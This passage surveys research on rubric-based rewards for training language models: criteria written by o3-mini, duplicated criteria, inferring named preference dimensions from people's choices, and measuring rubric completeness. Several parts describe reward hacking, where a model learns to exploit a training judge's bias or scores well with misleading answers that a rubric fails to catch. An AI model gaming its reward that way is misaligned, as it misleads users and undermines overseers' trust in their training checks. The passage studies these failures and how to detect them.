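The two rubric scores, which rose by 2.2 and 2.3 points, are the most relevant results because they use new questions and only human-written criteria. Most of that gain also appeared when o3-mini was given single answers instead of pairs, so comparing pairs mattered more on the other tests.

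### Who supplies the new criteria

People wrote the starting rubrics for OnlineRubrics, with about 10 criteria per general question and 18 per expert question, but o3-mini wrote every new criterion and chose its weight. When ALGAE proposes a feature for a robot, a person's demonstration indicates which path is better. o3-mini gets no human judgment about which answer is better, so a new criterion may reflect the model's own biases.

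One of the paper's examples shows how this can happen. A user with some glyoxal in the lab asks for an economical way to make another chemical from it and asks about the hazards. One of the new criteria rewards advice on scaling the process up beyond the lab bench, which the user didn't request. Practicality was also one of the most common themes across all the new criteria.

The gains on human-written rubrics suggest that such additions did more good than harm on average. But o3-mini was not a full substitute for people. The trained model scored 58.8 on the general rubrics when o3-mini wrote the entire rubric in advance, compared with 61.0 when people did.

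*RubricBench* (2026) describes a more serious failure. One request couldn't be fulfilled as stated, and the human-written rubric required the answer to say so. The model-written rubric instead checked for things like specific software libraries, so it accepted a misleading answer and rejected an honest one. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) investigates involving people more directly by learning criteria from the comments experts write in a text.

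A second judge can reveal some of the training judge's bias. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the same answers with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family every 20 training steps. A growing gap between their scores suggests that the model is learning to exploit the training judge's bias. However, both judges use the same rubric, so both would give full marks to an answer whose only flaw is one the rubric doesn't cover.

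### Counting one quality twice

Suppose someone adds a fourth criterion, also worth 5 points, for cutting the laptop's power immediately. Before the change, an answer that only advised turning the laptop off and unplugging it scored 5 out of 10, the same as one that only advised draining it and waiting. With the new criterion, the first answer scores 10 out of 15 and the second scores 5 out of 15.

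OnlineRubrics merges duplicates among the new criteria, but that step doesn't compare them with the original rubric. For that, the method relies on o3-mini, which sometimes repeats what the rubric already covers. In the chemistry example, the human rubric gives 5 points for starting from glyoxal, and a new criterion gives 4 more for nearly the same thing.

*Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives an example in which a less informative answer wins because its one recommendation satisfies three overlapping criteria. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) filters out redundant criteria and then weights the rest so that a group of correlated criteria can't dominate. These weights did better in its tests, but *From Structure to Validity* (2026) found no consistent gain from them.

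Two criteria with correlated marks are not always duplicates. They may describe the same quality, or they may describe different qualities that happen to occur together in the current answers, just as distance from the laptop is correlated with distance from the woman behind it. In the second case, reducing the weights would give too little weight to a separate quality, and training may later produce answers that have one quality without the other.

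*Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) combines criteria that a model writes in several roles and removes only exact duplicates. It argues that a model asked to merge similar criteria may introduce its own bias, and that repetition across roles can mean a criterion is important. Treating repetition this way is reasonable if the roles are independent, but when one model plays all of them, the repetition may only reflect what that model tends to mention.

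### Naming the reasons for people's choices

People can also help by choosing between options and checking what a system infers from their choices. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, July 2026) proposes a method for this, though a language model, Qwen3-32B, still writes the reasons for choosing each option in a pair. The model then condenses these reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as privacy for moral dilemmas or emotional depth for films.

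Next, the model judges which option in a pair ranks higher on each dimension, and the system turns these judgments into scores. A separate network represents every option as 4,096 numbers, and the system finds the weighted sum of those numbers that best predicts the scores on each dimension. The system then represents a person's preferences as a weight on each dimension, which it learns from their choices.

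The researchers tested this in two preregistered studies, with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. Each person made 20 choices. One group only chose. After each choice, a second group saw three inferences about their preferences and could confirm or remove each one, while a third group could change its strength, for example from "like" to "indifferent". These are the changes in accuracy on choices the system hadn't learned from, in percentage points:

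| Change to the system | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Ten named dimensions instead of ten random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Also letting people confirm or remove inferences | +4.5 | −0.7 (not significant) |
| Also letting people change an inference's strength | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The named dimensions improved prediction. They did better than random dimensions, though that is a weak comparison. On dilemmas they also did better than the ten directions along which the options varied most, and on films they did about as well. People's edits helped most when the system had seen only a few choices.

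In every case, participants preferred the profiles that included their edits, even for films with the confirm-or-remove option, where the edits had not improved accuracy. A person's approval of a named preference is therefore weak evidence that the system has found the right preference.

Participants also couldn't add a dimension. If their real reason wasn't among the ten, they could reject a wrong inference, which should reduce its weight, but they couldn't state their real reason.

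The researchers also derived 15 dimensions for language models' answers, including conciseness, clarity and depth, but didn't test them on people. These covered only 6% of the variation between answers, compared with about 15% for dilemmas and films. They also overlapped more, which would make double-counting a greater risk. On average, the other 14 dimensions could predict 46% of the variation in any one, compared with 12% for dilemmas.

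Wojtowicz and colleagues contrast their approach with work by Movva and colleagues (2025), who label features in data that people have already annotated with their preferences. Such methods can find only features that varied in those data. For example, if no answer suggested heating a laptop in an oven, the preferences contain no evidence about that advice. Wojtowicz and colleagues instead ask a model for reasons, which doesn't require existing human judgments. But the reasons still concern pairs of answers from a given collection, so their approach will probably also miss any fault that appears in none of those pairs.

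Another option is to fix the list of criteria in advance. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) uses ten concepts, such as helpfulness and truthfulness, with weights that depend on the question. The system requests labels for the concepts it can learn most about. Its concept scores became accurate sooner than with random requests, but it predicted which answer people would prefer about equally well either way. Measuring the ten concepts more accurately also can't reveal a criterion missing from the list.

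### Measuring what a rubric leaves out

Researchers usually measure a generated rubric's completeness by *recall*, the share of an expert's criteria that the rubric contains. The best recall in *RubricBench* was 53.8%, from a method that starts with broad criteria chosen by people.

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, had a model write rubrics for reviewing documents in company takeovers and similar deals. On four test tasks, the model's full pool of candidate criteria had a recall of 87.6%, measured against experts' criteria. When the system kept only the 60 top-ranked candidates, recall fell to 34.9%. A different choice of 60 would have kept recall at 87.6%, so the ranking caused the drop.

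The ranking favours criteria that resemble many others in the pool, so it tends to keep repeated ideas and drop rare ones. Repetition seems to be a poor guide to importance here, contrary to the argument for keeping similar criteria from several roles. But the evidence comes from only four tasks, and the same model wrote the criteria and decided which ones matched the experts'.

Using recall also means treating the expert's rubric as complete. In HealthBench, a medical test with rubrics written by physicians, Mahmoud and colleagues found that 76% of the weight still went to criteria that reward a response for including something. A generated rubric could match such a rubric perfectly and still lack the warnings that the physicians left out.

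*Rubricon* (2026) looks for missing criteria without an expert's list. A model writes an answer that meets every existing criterion, and a second query checks it for missing facts, caveats or safety issues. For the laptop question, this might add advice to back up files. It probably wouldn't add a rule against ovens, because the prompt calls for a careful, expert answer, which wouldn't suggest using an oven.

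To find a missing criterion, someone has to look for bad answers that score well. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair such weaknesses before training starts, while *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria during training in response to the model's own errors. Revising them during training can catch exploits that the model finds and nobody thought to test, but only if someone or something recognises the high-scoring answers as bad.
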